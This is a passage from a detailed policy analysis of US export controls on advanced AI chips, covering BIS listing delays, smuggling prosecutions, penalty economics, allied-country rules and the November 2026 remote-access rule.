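A staff shortage is the weakest explanation. Federal personnel data reported by Bloomberg in spring 2026 showed that BIS had 19 percent fewer employees than in 2024. If listings had fallen from their 2023 level in the same proportion, the bureau would still have added more than 370 parties a year. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled people, including semiconductor experts, had left over 18 months, so the bureau lost a larger share of its experience than of its staff. But officials had already flagged more than 100 companies, which suggests much of the research was done. Once the pressure was high enough, BIS listed seven companies within days.

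Commerce also appears to have used some of its scarce staff for other work. The Atlantic reported that three or four BIS agents at a time had served on Lutnick's security detail, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited credible threats against him. The detail took about 2 percent of the bureau's fewer than 200 agents, far too few for their absence to have stopped the listings.

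Trade diplomacy is the better-supported explanation. The additions stopped the month Trump and Xi agreed to their truce, Reuters' sources gave the truce as the reason for holding back the 100 companies, and the government openly suspended the Affiliates Rule as a concession in the same negotiations. Staffing can't have had much to do with that suspension, because BIS estimated it would save only 245 license applications a year, less than 1 percent of the total.

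But this explanation doesn't fit the Megaspeed case well. Bessent, who announced the extension of the truce, wanted to list the company, as did the State Department and, if Axios is right, the President. Lutnick may have worried more about China's reaction than the people managing relations with China did, or he may have had another reason.

The gap in listings also extended to companies with no obvious connection to China. Nine of the 32 additions in September 2025 were outside mainland China, in places such as Türkiye, India and the United Arab Emirates, and some of the 32 involved supplies to Russia's military or to Iran. Listing more companies like these wouldn't have broken a promise to Beijing. Officials unsure what the truce allowed might have stopped all listings to be safe, or Kessler's close control over decisions might have slowed listings, as it reportedly slowed licenses.

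The duty to promote exports would explain a reluctance to list large customers of American companies. Commerce made a similar argument when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation." CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports, citing people familiar with the department, that its leadership cut back investigations involving Nvidia chips after repeated meetings with the company's executives. Lutnick's spokesman denies any interference.

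If those accounts are true, they describe one company's access to senior officials, which is different from a legal duty to promote exports. The duty may still have made that access seem normal, because listening to exporters is part of the Secretary's job. But the same leaders were also holding up licenses for American exporters, which officials trying to maximize sales wouldn't do.

Diplomacy probably kept the Chinese companies off the list, and something inside Commerce probably delayed Megaspeed. The evidence for the second claim comes mostly from anonymous sources and from Bessent, who was in a dispute with Lutnick.

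The committee's records should show whether any department formally proposed listing Megaspeed and, if so, when the chair circulated the proposal. If the chair held it back, Commerce caused the delay. If every department agreed to postpone the vote, State and Defense share the responsibility, whatever Bessent said on television. If the committee approved the listing and BIS didn't publish it, the bureau's correspondence would show whether the White House had asked BIS to wait.

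A list of the 100 flagged companies, with their countries and their purchases from American suppliers, would help show whether companies were held back for diplomatic reasons or to promote exports. It would suggest the truce was the reason if those held back were mostly Chinese, whether or not they bought much from the United States, and that sales were the reason if they were mostly big customers, wherever they were based.

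The truce expires on January 10, 2027. If it lapses and BIS soon lists dozens of Chinese companies without adding staff, diplomacy was probably the main obstacle to listing them. If Congress pays for hundreds of new employees and BIS still lists almost no new companies, a shortage of staff was probably not the main obstacle.

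## How violations are found and punished

License requirements and listings stop companies that intend to obey them. To stop the others, BIS has to find the shipment, prove where it went, and impose a penalty that costs the seller more than the sale earned.

### Where leads come from

Investigators rarely catch a chip on its way out of the country. More often they start from a document, a payment or a tip.

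Exporters declare what they are shipping, to whom and where, and analysts can compare these declarations with other records. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a small company near Houston, falsified his declarations by describing Nvidia processors as adapter cards and computer servers, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). His company had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors traced to China. It had been inactive for ten years before it began buying chips in October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Commerce agents stopped 32 of its chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China and that agents stopped about $100 million more from leaving. Hsu pleaded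 guilty, in what the US attorney called the first conviction for diverting AI chips.

Companies also supply leads, sometimes about their own violations. A company that reports itself can expect a lower penalty. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes how Exyte, a German engineering company, disclosed that its Shanghai office had caused the transfer of more than 800 items, worth about $2.85 million, to a listed Chinese chip factory. Exyte paid $1.5 million, though BIS could have demanded more than $5 million. Companies mostly disclose violations their managers didn't intend, because people running a smuggling scheme have no reason to report it.

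BIS can also learn about buyers from their suppliers. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), BIS opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, and then turned to Nvidia's sales records.

Other leads come from intelligence agencies, undercover agents and the press. In New Jersey an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. At a House hearing in February 2026, a speaker said BIS had learned of at least one case from a tech blog, according to a summary by Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings.

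Until November 2026, exporters could generally send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a license, so BIS received no application naming the buyer and could not check the buyer before the sale. The new chip rule adds license requirements for those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers that meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. License applications will give BIS names and quantities in advance. Smugglers can still lie on them, but investigators will be able to check what they claim.

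### What an end-use check can establish

The bureau conducted 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, 46 percent more than the 1,033 it conducted in 2013. Kessler wants to increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. If 25 officials had done all the 2023 checks, each would have done about 60, across all kinds of dual-use items.

Kessler didn't say how many of the 25 cover Southeast Asia, which most of the alleged chip schemes passed through. In the early 2020s BIS relied on a single export control officer in Singapore for the whole region.

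BIS also sends agents from the United States on short trips. In countries where it has no officer, it has used embassy staff from the Foreign Commercial Service, which is part of the International Trade Administration. An official whose main job is to find foreign customers for American companies may therefore have to judge whether one of those customers is honest. The official probably knows the local market better than a visiting agent would, but has less reason to look for violations.

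Suppose the owner of a data center in Malaysia bought 2,000 servers and secretly sent 200 of them to China. An officer visiting the site doesn't need to count them all. If the officer picks 30 serial numbers at random from the invoice and asks to see those machines, the chance that all 30 are there is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent. The check would take a morning and would detect that servers are missing about 96 percent of the time.

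That result holds only if the officer can tell a real server from a fake, and only for the day of the visit. The owner could truck the other 1,800 away the next morning, and BIS would learn of it only if it returned or someone told it. A check also can't show who uses the servers over the internet, which is why the November rule relies on data centers to vet their own customers.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, over servers that a company in Southeast Asia had bought and secretly sent on to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men filled rented storage space with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, which audited the buyer in August 2025. Some of the dummies were used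 again for a Commerce inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies.

Sun pleaded guilty in the fall of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The indictment also alleges that he made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement whether the officer believed him.

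An officer could detect this trick by asking the owner to switch on a random sample of the machines, because Nvidia's processors report their identity electronically and a sticker doesn't change that. Servers in a warehouse aren't plugged in, but expensive servers still in their boxes months after delivery are suspicious in themselves, because they lose value and earn nothing.

### Why the host government has to agree

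BIS agents can search a warehouse in Texas with a warrant, but in Singapore or Malaysia they have no police powers and need the host government's permission to work. In June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive, at least five months after BIS opened the investigation.

China's Commerce Ministry has to arrange any end-use check in China, and for long periods it arranged few. Under a policy BIS adopted in response in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American supplies harder to get. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the buyer to the Entity List. This pushes the buyer, which usually wants the check to happen, to press its own government to allow it.

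Friendly governments also have reasons to hesitate. A country that has attracted billions of dollars of data centers may not want foreign agents visiting them often, and its own law may not make it a crime to send a chip on to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would go.

Some governments do more than others to prosecute violations. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The case took few BIS resources, and Taiwan can question witnesses whom American agents can't compel to talk.

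### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, has the most complete estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

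Epoch AI started with the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news investigations. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the low end of its estimated range for smuggled chips. The rest of the range allows for undocumented smuggling, which is much harder to estimate.

Nearly 300,000 is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, by Epoch AI's count, which puts that total at about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about 19 percent of China's computing power at the low end of the range, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the high end. Smuggling would be a serious leak at the low end, while at the high end it would have supplied more than all other sources combined and the controls would have failed at their main purpose.

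An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covered only 2024. CNAS (2025) used a probabilistic model and put the number of smuggled chips at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Part of its evidence came from sellers' offers, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips. The two estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different periods and use different units.

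Customs statistics can also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap of about $3 billion, because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have less to fear from Chinese ones. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one recording where goods were made and the other where they were going, and not every server contains advanced AI chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but it doesn't prove the amount.

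### The main indictments

The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling.

The Super Micro case is by far the largest. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and another defendant is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors haven't charged the company and allege that the men deceived its compliance staff.

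The other cases are smaller but follow a similar route. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China. Three other people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to send through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Except where defendants have pleaded guilty, these are allegations.

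The cases also give a rough idea of how long a scheme can run. According to the indictment, Sun and others began theirs around October 2023, and prosecutors announced the charges about two and a half years later. Hsu bought from an American supplier and shipped the goods himself, and his scheme ran for about seven months.

### The civil maximum and Applied Materials

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company meant to break the law. The maximum penalty per violation is about $374,000 (the statute's $300,000, adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

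The clearest example is Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories. Until September 2020 it could lawfully sell much of its equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and it had sold SMIC about $1.4 billion worth since 2016, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. That month BIS told the company by letter that certain sales to SMIC now required a license. In December the government put SMIC on the Entity List.

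Applied Materials then began building machines in Massachusetts, shipping them to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and sending them on to SMIC. Its compliance staff reasoned that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products under "substantial transformation", a customs law test that decides which country an import comes from. BIS replied that the EAR does not contain this test. Nearly all the parts had come from the United States, and BIS concluded that the company had adopted the process only to supply SMIC without a license.

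Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* gives the penalty as $252,500,300, for 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022. This was twice the value of the transactions, which were therefore worth about $126.25 million. BIS valued 54 completed shipments at about $118.45 million. The other two violations, which presumably include the attempted shipments in the charges, account for the remaining $7.8 million.

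With the fixed sum, the maximum penalty would have been 56 times $374,000, or about $21 million. The rule on transaction value raised it twelvefold. Still, Applied Materials had been selling SMIC nearly $300 million of equipment a year before the letter, so the penalty equaled about ten months of those sales.

### Four corporate cases

*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes the two other large recent cases. In one, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, admitted 61 violations. BIS said the company had reason to know that one of its customers was an alias for a Chinese military university on the Entity List. After Cadence's lawyers noticed the warning signs and worked to drop that customer, it kept supplying an associated company.

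Two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and car software with American-derived equipment and supplied them to Huawei or its affiliates. Supplying them required a license under a foreign direct product rule from 2020. Bosch reported itself, and BIS found that Bosch's small American export compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with the new rule.

The largest stand-alone penalty in the bureau's history dates from 2023, when Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives.

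| Company | Violations | Settlement | Penalty | Individuals charged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seagate | 2020–21 | April 2023 | $300 million | None announced |
| Cadence | 2015–21 | July 2025 | $95 million to BIS; about $140 million including the criminal case | None announced, but the company pleaded guilty |
| Applied Materials | 2020–22 | February 2026 | $252.5 million | None announced |
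| Bosch | After the 2020 rule | June 2026 | About $36 million | None announced; Justice declined to prosecute the company |

Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials settled about one and a half to four years after their last violations. By the time Applied Materials paid its fine, SMIC had been able to use some of the machines for almost five years, and a fine doesn't recover them.

In these four cases no employee has gone to prison, while the people accused of smuggling servers face up to 20 years for the main charge alone. One explanation is that a criminal conviction requires a willful violation, and an employee who misreads a complicated rule hasn't committed one. This explanation fits Bosch and perhaps Applied Materials, but it fits Cadence less well, because Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime and a company can act only through its employees.

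Seagate's penalty was the largest in dollars but lenient as a share of the maximum BIS could have sought. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion and the maximum was twice that, about $2.2 billion, of which Seagate paid about a seventh. Applied Materials paid the maximum in its own case. By that measure BIS has become much tougher, at least in that case.

### The ban that BIS suspends

BIS can impose stronger penalties than fines, such as export bans. It also imposed a three-year export ban on Applied Materials, but suspended it as long as the company pays its fine and completes two audits.

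In 2018 BIS carried out a threat to bar American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement. Within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in return for $1 billion, another $400 million held in escrow, and new management.

A ban can frighten a company far more than a fine, but the government found it hard to keep one in place even against a Chinese company. A ban on Applied Materials would end an American manufacturer's sales abroad, and competitors in Japan and the Netherlands would take many of the orders. The Commerce Department would have to do this deliberately, despite its duty to promote exports. Large American exporters can reasonably guess that it wouldn't, so the penalty they expect is a fine.

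### The totals for 2024 and 2025

In a joint statement in November 2026, Commerce and Justice called the rise in Kessler's totals, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration.

The 2025 total excludes the Applied Materials settlement because BIS announced it in February 2026. That month, Peters (2026), the head of Export Enforcement, gave a breakdown for fiscal 2025: $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, over $81 million in property forfeited in criminal cases, and $5 million in restitution. These add up to at least $278 million. The remaining $46 million of the 2025 total may reflect a different twelve-month period or another way of counting.

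BIS itself imposed only about $108 million of Kessler's figure. If the periods roughly match, the other two-thirds came from criminal cases brought by Justice Department prosecutors. BIS agents worked with them, so the bureau can claim some credit, but the figure overstates what BIS does with its own powers.

The Cadence case accounts for about half of the $278 million and for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties the bureau imposed in fiscal 2025. Without it, the administrative penalties would have been about $13 million, less than Kessler's total for 2024.

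The increase in penalties from 2024 to 2025 mostly disappears if 2023 is the starting point. That year, also under the Biden administration, Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million, nearly as much as the total for 2025.

Kessler said in July 2026 that administrative penalties had already doubled compared with 2025. The 2026 penalties against Applied Materials, Bosch and Exyte total about $290 million, and Applied Materials accounts for 87 percent of that. The conduct in all four large cases began before Trump returned to office, and in Cadence's case it began a decade before.

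The administration has better evidence than the totals. It demanded the legal maximum from a major American company, and prosecutors have charged more people over AI chips than ever before. These are real changes, and large cases may deter more than many small ones, because every compliance department in the industry reads about them. But a company can learn little about its own chance of being caught from a record that depends on one settlement a year.

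GAO reports that the bureau's preventive actions and cases leading to charges rose from 1,403 in 2013 to 1,846 in 2023. The increase is hard to interpret because a warning letter counts the same as a seizure.

Several observers also question whether fines address the right problem. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Bosch's team didn't understand a rule, and Applied Materials' staff applied the wrong test. Better guidance could have prevented Bosch's violation and possibly Applied Materials', but it would not have prevented the use of dummy servers.

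Peters argued for higher maximum penalties. He pointed out that violations of the separate rules on arms exports can cost about $1.2 million per transaction, compared with $374,000 under ECRA. This difference matters little for AI chips, because ECRA also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value, which exceeds $1.2 million on any sale above $600,000, about the price of a few servers. A higher multiple would make more difference, if BIS asked for it.

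### Whether breaking the rules pays

A company that cares only about money will break the rules if its profit on the sale is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose it can sell $100 million of equipment to a listed buyer at a profit of $40 million, and BIS would impose the maximum penalty of $200 million if it caught the company. The sale is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 20 percent, because 20 percent of $200 million is $40 million.

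A delayed penalty costs the violator less. If the company pays a $200 million penalty five years later and can earn 10 percent a year on its money in the meantime, the penalty costs it about $124 million in today's terms. The sale is then profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 32 percent.

The result depends even more on how much BIS settles for. Seagate paid about 27 percent of the value of its sales. At that rate the penalty here would be $27 million, and the company would still gain $13 million even if it were certain to be caught.

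Exyte paid about 53 percent of the value of the goods after disclosing its violations. At that rate, a company that disclosed a violation involving $100 million of equipment would pay $53 million. If the penalty for being caught were $200 million, disclosure would make financial sense only when the chance of being caught exceeded about 26 percent. If BIS became worse at finding violations, companies would also disclose fewer of them.

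The civil penalty hardly matters to a smuggler. Hsu's company had almost nothing the government could collect. Suppose a broker pays $10 million for servers and resells them in China for $13 million. If agents seize the servers he loses $10 million, and if they don't he makes $3 million, so he profits on average unless the chance of seizure is above 23 percent. The threat of prison is a further deterrent, but its strength depends on whether the broker expects to be within reach of an American court.

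The main inputs are all unknown. Companies don't publish their profits on illegal sales, the likely settlement ranges from a seventh of the maximum to the full amount, and the cost of lawyers, audits and lost customers differs for every firm.

The chance of being caught is the hardest to establish. Epoch AI's figures give a rough ceiling for chips. Documented smuggling is about 45 percent of its median estimate of total smuggling and about 19 percent of its highest estimate. But the documented cases include some that journalists found and nobody has punished, so the chance of a penalty must be lower. Many of the documented chips also came from one large scheme, and a small dealer may be much harder to find.

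BIS could estimate the chance that a diverter is caught better than anyone outside it. Officers presumably choose most of their end-use checks because something looks suspicious, so the results can't show how common violations are among ordinary buyers. If BIS picked 200 foreign buyers of advanced chips at random each year, visited them with little notice and had them switch on a sample of their servers, the share with missing machines would be a fair estimate of how many buyers divert chips. BIS could then compare that estimate with the number of diverters it had already found by other means. Each of the 25 officials abroad would make eight visits a year.

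## Conditions on allied countries and their companies

BIS needs a host government's permission to inspect a buyer abroad, but it can deny that buyer chips without anyone's permission. Since January 2025 it has used this power to make demands of friendly governments and their companies. It has since dropped, suspended or rewritten many of those demands.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers the country was in. The top tier consisted of 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, whose companies could buy almost freely. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in this tier. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were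 in the bottom tier and could expect refusals. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore, were in the middle tier.

The rule capped each middle-tier country at 790 million total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. TPP, the EAR's measure of chip computing power, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the cap came to roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

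Data center companies could also avoid the caps by obtaining approved status. A company from a top-tier country could get one approval for sites across most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Approved operators would have had to meet federal cybersecurity standards, control access to their buildings, screen their staff and report to BIS.

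The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros), unless the developer had published the weights. The rule's main aim was to keep computing power and models from China, but a duty to protect weights is a safety condition, so the rule is the closest BIS has come to imposing such conditions on allies.

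Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce it, saying among other reasons that downgrading dozens of countries to second-tier status would have harmed relations with them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the EAR still contained a worldwide license requirement for the next 18 months, while BIS enforced the older requirement, which covered fewer countries. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers, the special status for approved data centers and the control on model weights.

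Nobody ever had to meet the security conditions, so the episode can't show whether allied data centers would have met them. It is also fairly normal for a new administration to drop its predecessor's rule before anyone depends on it. But a middle-tier company that had started spending money on better security to qualify for approval could no longer get that status.

### Korean and Taiwanese chip plants in China

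Some allied companies depended on BIS approval to import equipment for their plants in China. The South Korean memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix run large plants there that use a lot of American equipment, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. When BIS restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted these plants for a year. In October 2023 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended approval to keep importing equipment, and TSMC later received a similar approval.

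On August 29, 2025, four days after South Korea's president met Trump at the White House, BIS announced that the Korean approvals would end on December 31. Within days it announced the same for TSMC. BIS called the approvals a loophole because American-owned factories in China had no such privilege. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. It estimated that the change would add about 1,000 license applications a year. Around the turn of the year, BIS instead replaced the three companies' open-ended approvals, which had lasted about two years, with approvals for 2026 that will expire at the end of this month.

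The bureau had a reasonable case for yearly approvals, because an approval with no end date for advanced equipment going to China gives the government little chance to reconsider. A yearly approval would also suit a safety condition better than a single license, because the operator would have to reapply every year and BIS could ask what had gone wrong since the last approval. But Samsung and SK Hynix had invested billions of dollars in these plants, and they can no longer count on being able to maintain them beyond the next December. The South Korean government has the same worry each year, whatever else it is negotiating with Washington.

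### The United Arab Emirates

Buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023 because BIS treated the country as a possible route for chips to China. In July 2026, BIS eased its controls on the UAE by moving it into Country Group A:5, which National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes as generally reserved for close allies and partners.

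The new status did much less for Emirati companies than the announcement suggested. BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips and exempted a list of approved buyers: UAE government agencies, eight American technology companies (including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, the AI group G42 and its cloud business Core42. The American companies' approval has no end date. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) notes that approval for the two Emirati companies expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts. To stay on the list after that, they must apply again or become "U.S. companies". Any other private Emirati company has to ask BIS for an advisory opinion, under a process that National Law Review calls "undefined".

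BIS justified easing export controls on the UAE by citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) also connects the approvals to the UAE's promise of matching investment in the United States. Another government would have trouble telling from this how much a good record on diversion would count without a military partnership or investment.

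Law firms disagree on whether BIS tightened the rules again in November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the license requirement for the UAE as new. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) treats it as a continuation of the July rule, which seems right because that rule had kept the requirement. BIS had to name the UAE separately in November because it was repealing the worldwide requirement and the UAE was no longer in the groups covered by the older requirement. License applications for the UAE also start from a presumption of approval. The rules for the UAE did tighten through the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which applies in every country.

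### The November 2026 rule

Before November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could usually rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule controls the chips that make renting possible but doesn't forbid renting itself. The two parts of the rule that matter most to allies work differently.

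One part of the rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because BIS counts linked data centers together. It also can't avoid the limit by renting to a third-country company that trains models for a Chinese customer.

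The one exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. The data center may run these for a Chinese company without a license, as long as BIS receives a report and the chips do nothing else for that company. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify.

Exporters must also check how the data center vets its customers. Holland & Knight warns that if the data center won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A&O Shearman treats the refusal only as a red flag, which would be less strict for the exporter.

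If a data center starts providing more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies after its chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a license for those chips. Owners and operators of data centers that were already doing so before the rule must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. A pending application may not be enough. An operator that applied on December 10 would leave BIS 69 days to decide. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, but in the CSIS survey the median wait for companies whose main market was not China was 135 days.

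The other part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. National Law Review reports that BIS will decide case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. Case-by-case review is stricter than the presumption of approval for Saudi Arabia. It is also, on paper, the standard BIS has applied to H200 sales to China since January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of denial, though the tests within each review differ.

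Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license. Instead, the exporter files a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. American companies are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

BIS also warned governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, more license requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or listings and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. A country could lose access to the American market for unrelated goods because its data centers broke American chip rules. The threat to lower a country's status came 18 months after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, which it did partly to avoid downgrading friendly countries.

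The rule affects chip designers in Israel, even though Israel isn't one of the five countries. A foreign factory that makes an advanced chip now needs a license to hand it over unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight point out that designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so those that BIS hasn't already approved will face immediate disruption.

The bureau also reinterpreted an older rule. Exporters already needed a license to ship chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always covered shipments to a foreign data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, using more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The positions of 2009 and 2014 do not necessarily contradict this, because they concerned a service and the requirement concerns a shipment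 of hardware. But a company that took those positions as permission could now owe a penalty.

### A data center in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in the state of Johor with 5,000 H200 chips. A Chinese video company rents 1,000 of them for a model that generates clips, a Singaporean software company rents 500, and Malaysian banks use the rest.

The video company's chips come to about 16 million TPP, so the operator needs a license by February 17. The exemption for recommender systems doesn't apply because the model makes video. The operator could avoid needing a license by cutting the customer back to 700 chips, or 11.2 million TPP, which is under the limit.

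Suppose the Singaporean company is using its 500 chips to adapt a model for a Chinese retailer. The operator is then supplying 1,200 chips' worth of computing power, about 19 million TPP, to two Chinese users. Whether it has broken the limit depends on whether BIS adds the two users' computing power together. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while A&O Shearman and Holland & Knight refer to "companies". A careful operator would add them, but it would first have to learn about the retailer, and the Singaporean company may have promised to keep its client's name secret.

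Before November the operator would have had little reason to ask. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia lets its cloud partners do up to 49 percent of their business with Chinese customers and requires some information about customers. If the operator is a partner and the limit applied to its chips, it could have rented 2,450 of them to Chinese companies, more than three times the new threshold, without breaking Nvidia's terms.

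The operator then decides to drop all its Chinese business and buy 1,000 more chips. It still needs a license, because the chips are going to Malaysia. The licensing decision will depend partly on how good Malaysia's export controls are, which the operator can't change. An American cloud company in Malaysia can order the same chips without a license.

Finally, suppose BIS grants the license on condition that the operator reports serious AI incidents within three days. The operator would have to write the duty into its contracts and rely on the bank or software company to tell it when a system got out of control. An operator that rents out only space and power to customers with their own servers may know even less. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that such operators "may have limited visibility" of who ultimately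 uses the computing power.

### What an allied government would conclude

If BIS offered to let data centers in Malaysia or Poland that accept safety conditions buy advanced chips without individual licenses, officials there would judge the offer by what the bureau has done with its other rules.

They would believe the threat behind it, because BIS has listed companies in the region, can stop supplies quickly, and has announced in writing that it may punish governments too. They would be less worried about inspections. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Inspecting each one once a year would mean more than two visits a week, and BIS has 25 enforcement officials for the whole world outside the United States. A data center that reported nothing could reasonably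 expect no inspector to come.

Officials would also look at how long the bureau's rules last.

| Rule or approval | Began | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended approvals for Korean plants in China | October 2023 | Ended in December 2025, replaced with approvals for one year |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Dropped after four months, never enforced, repealed in November 2026 |
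| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended after six weeks, until at least January 10, 2027 |
| Approval for two Emirati companies | July 2026 | Expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts |
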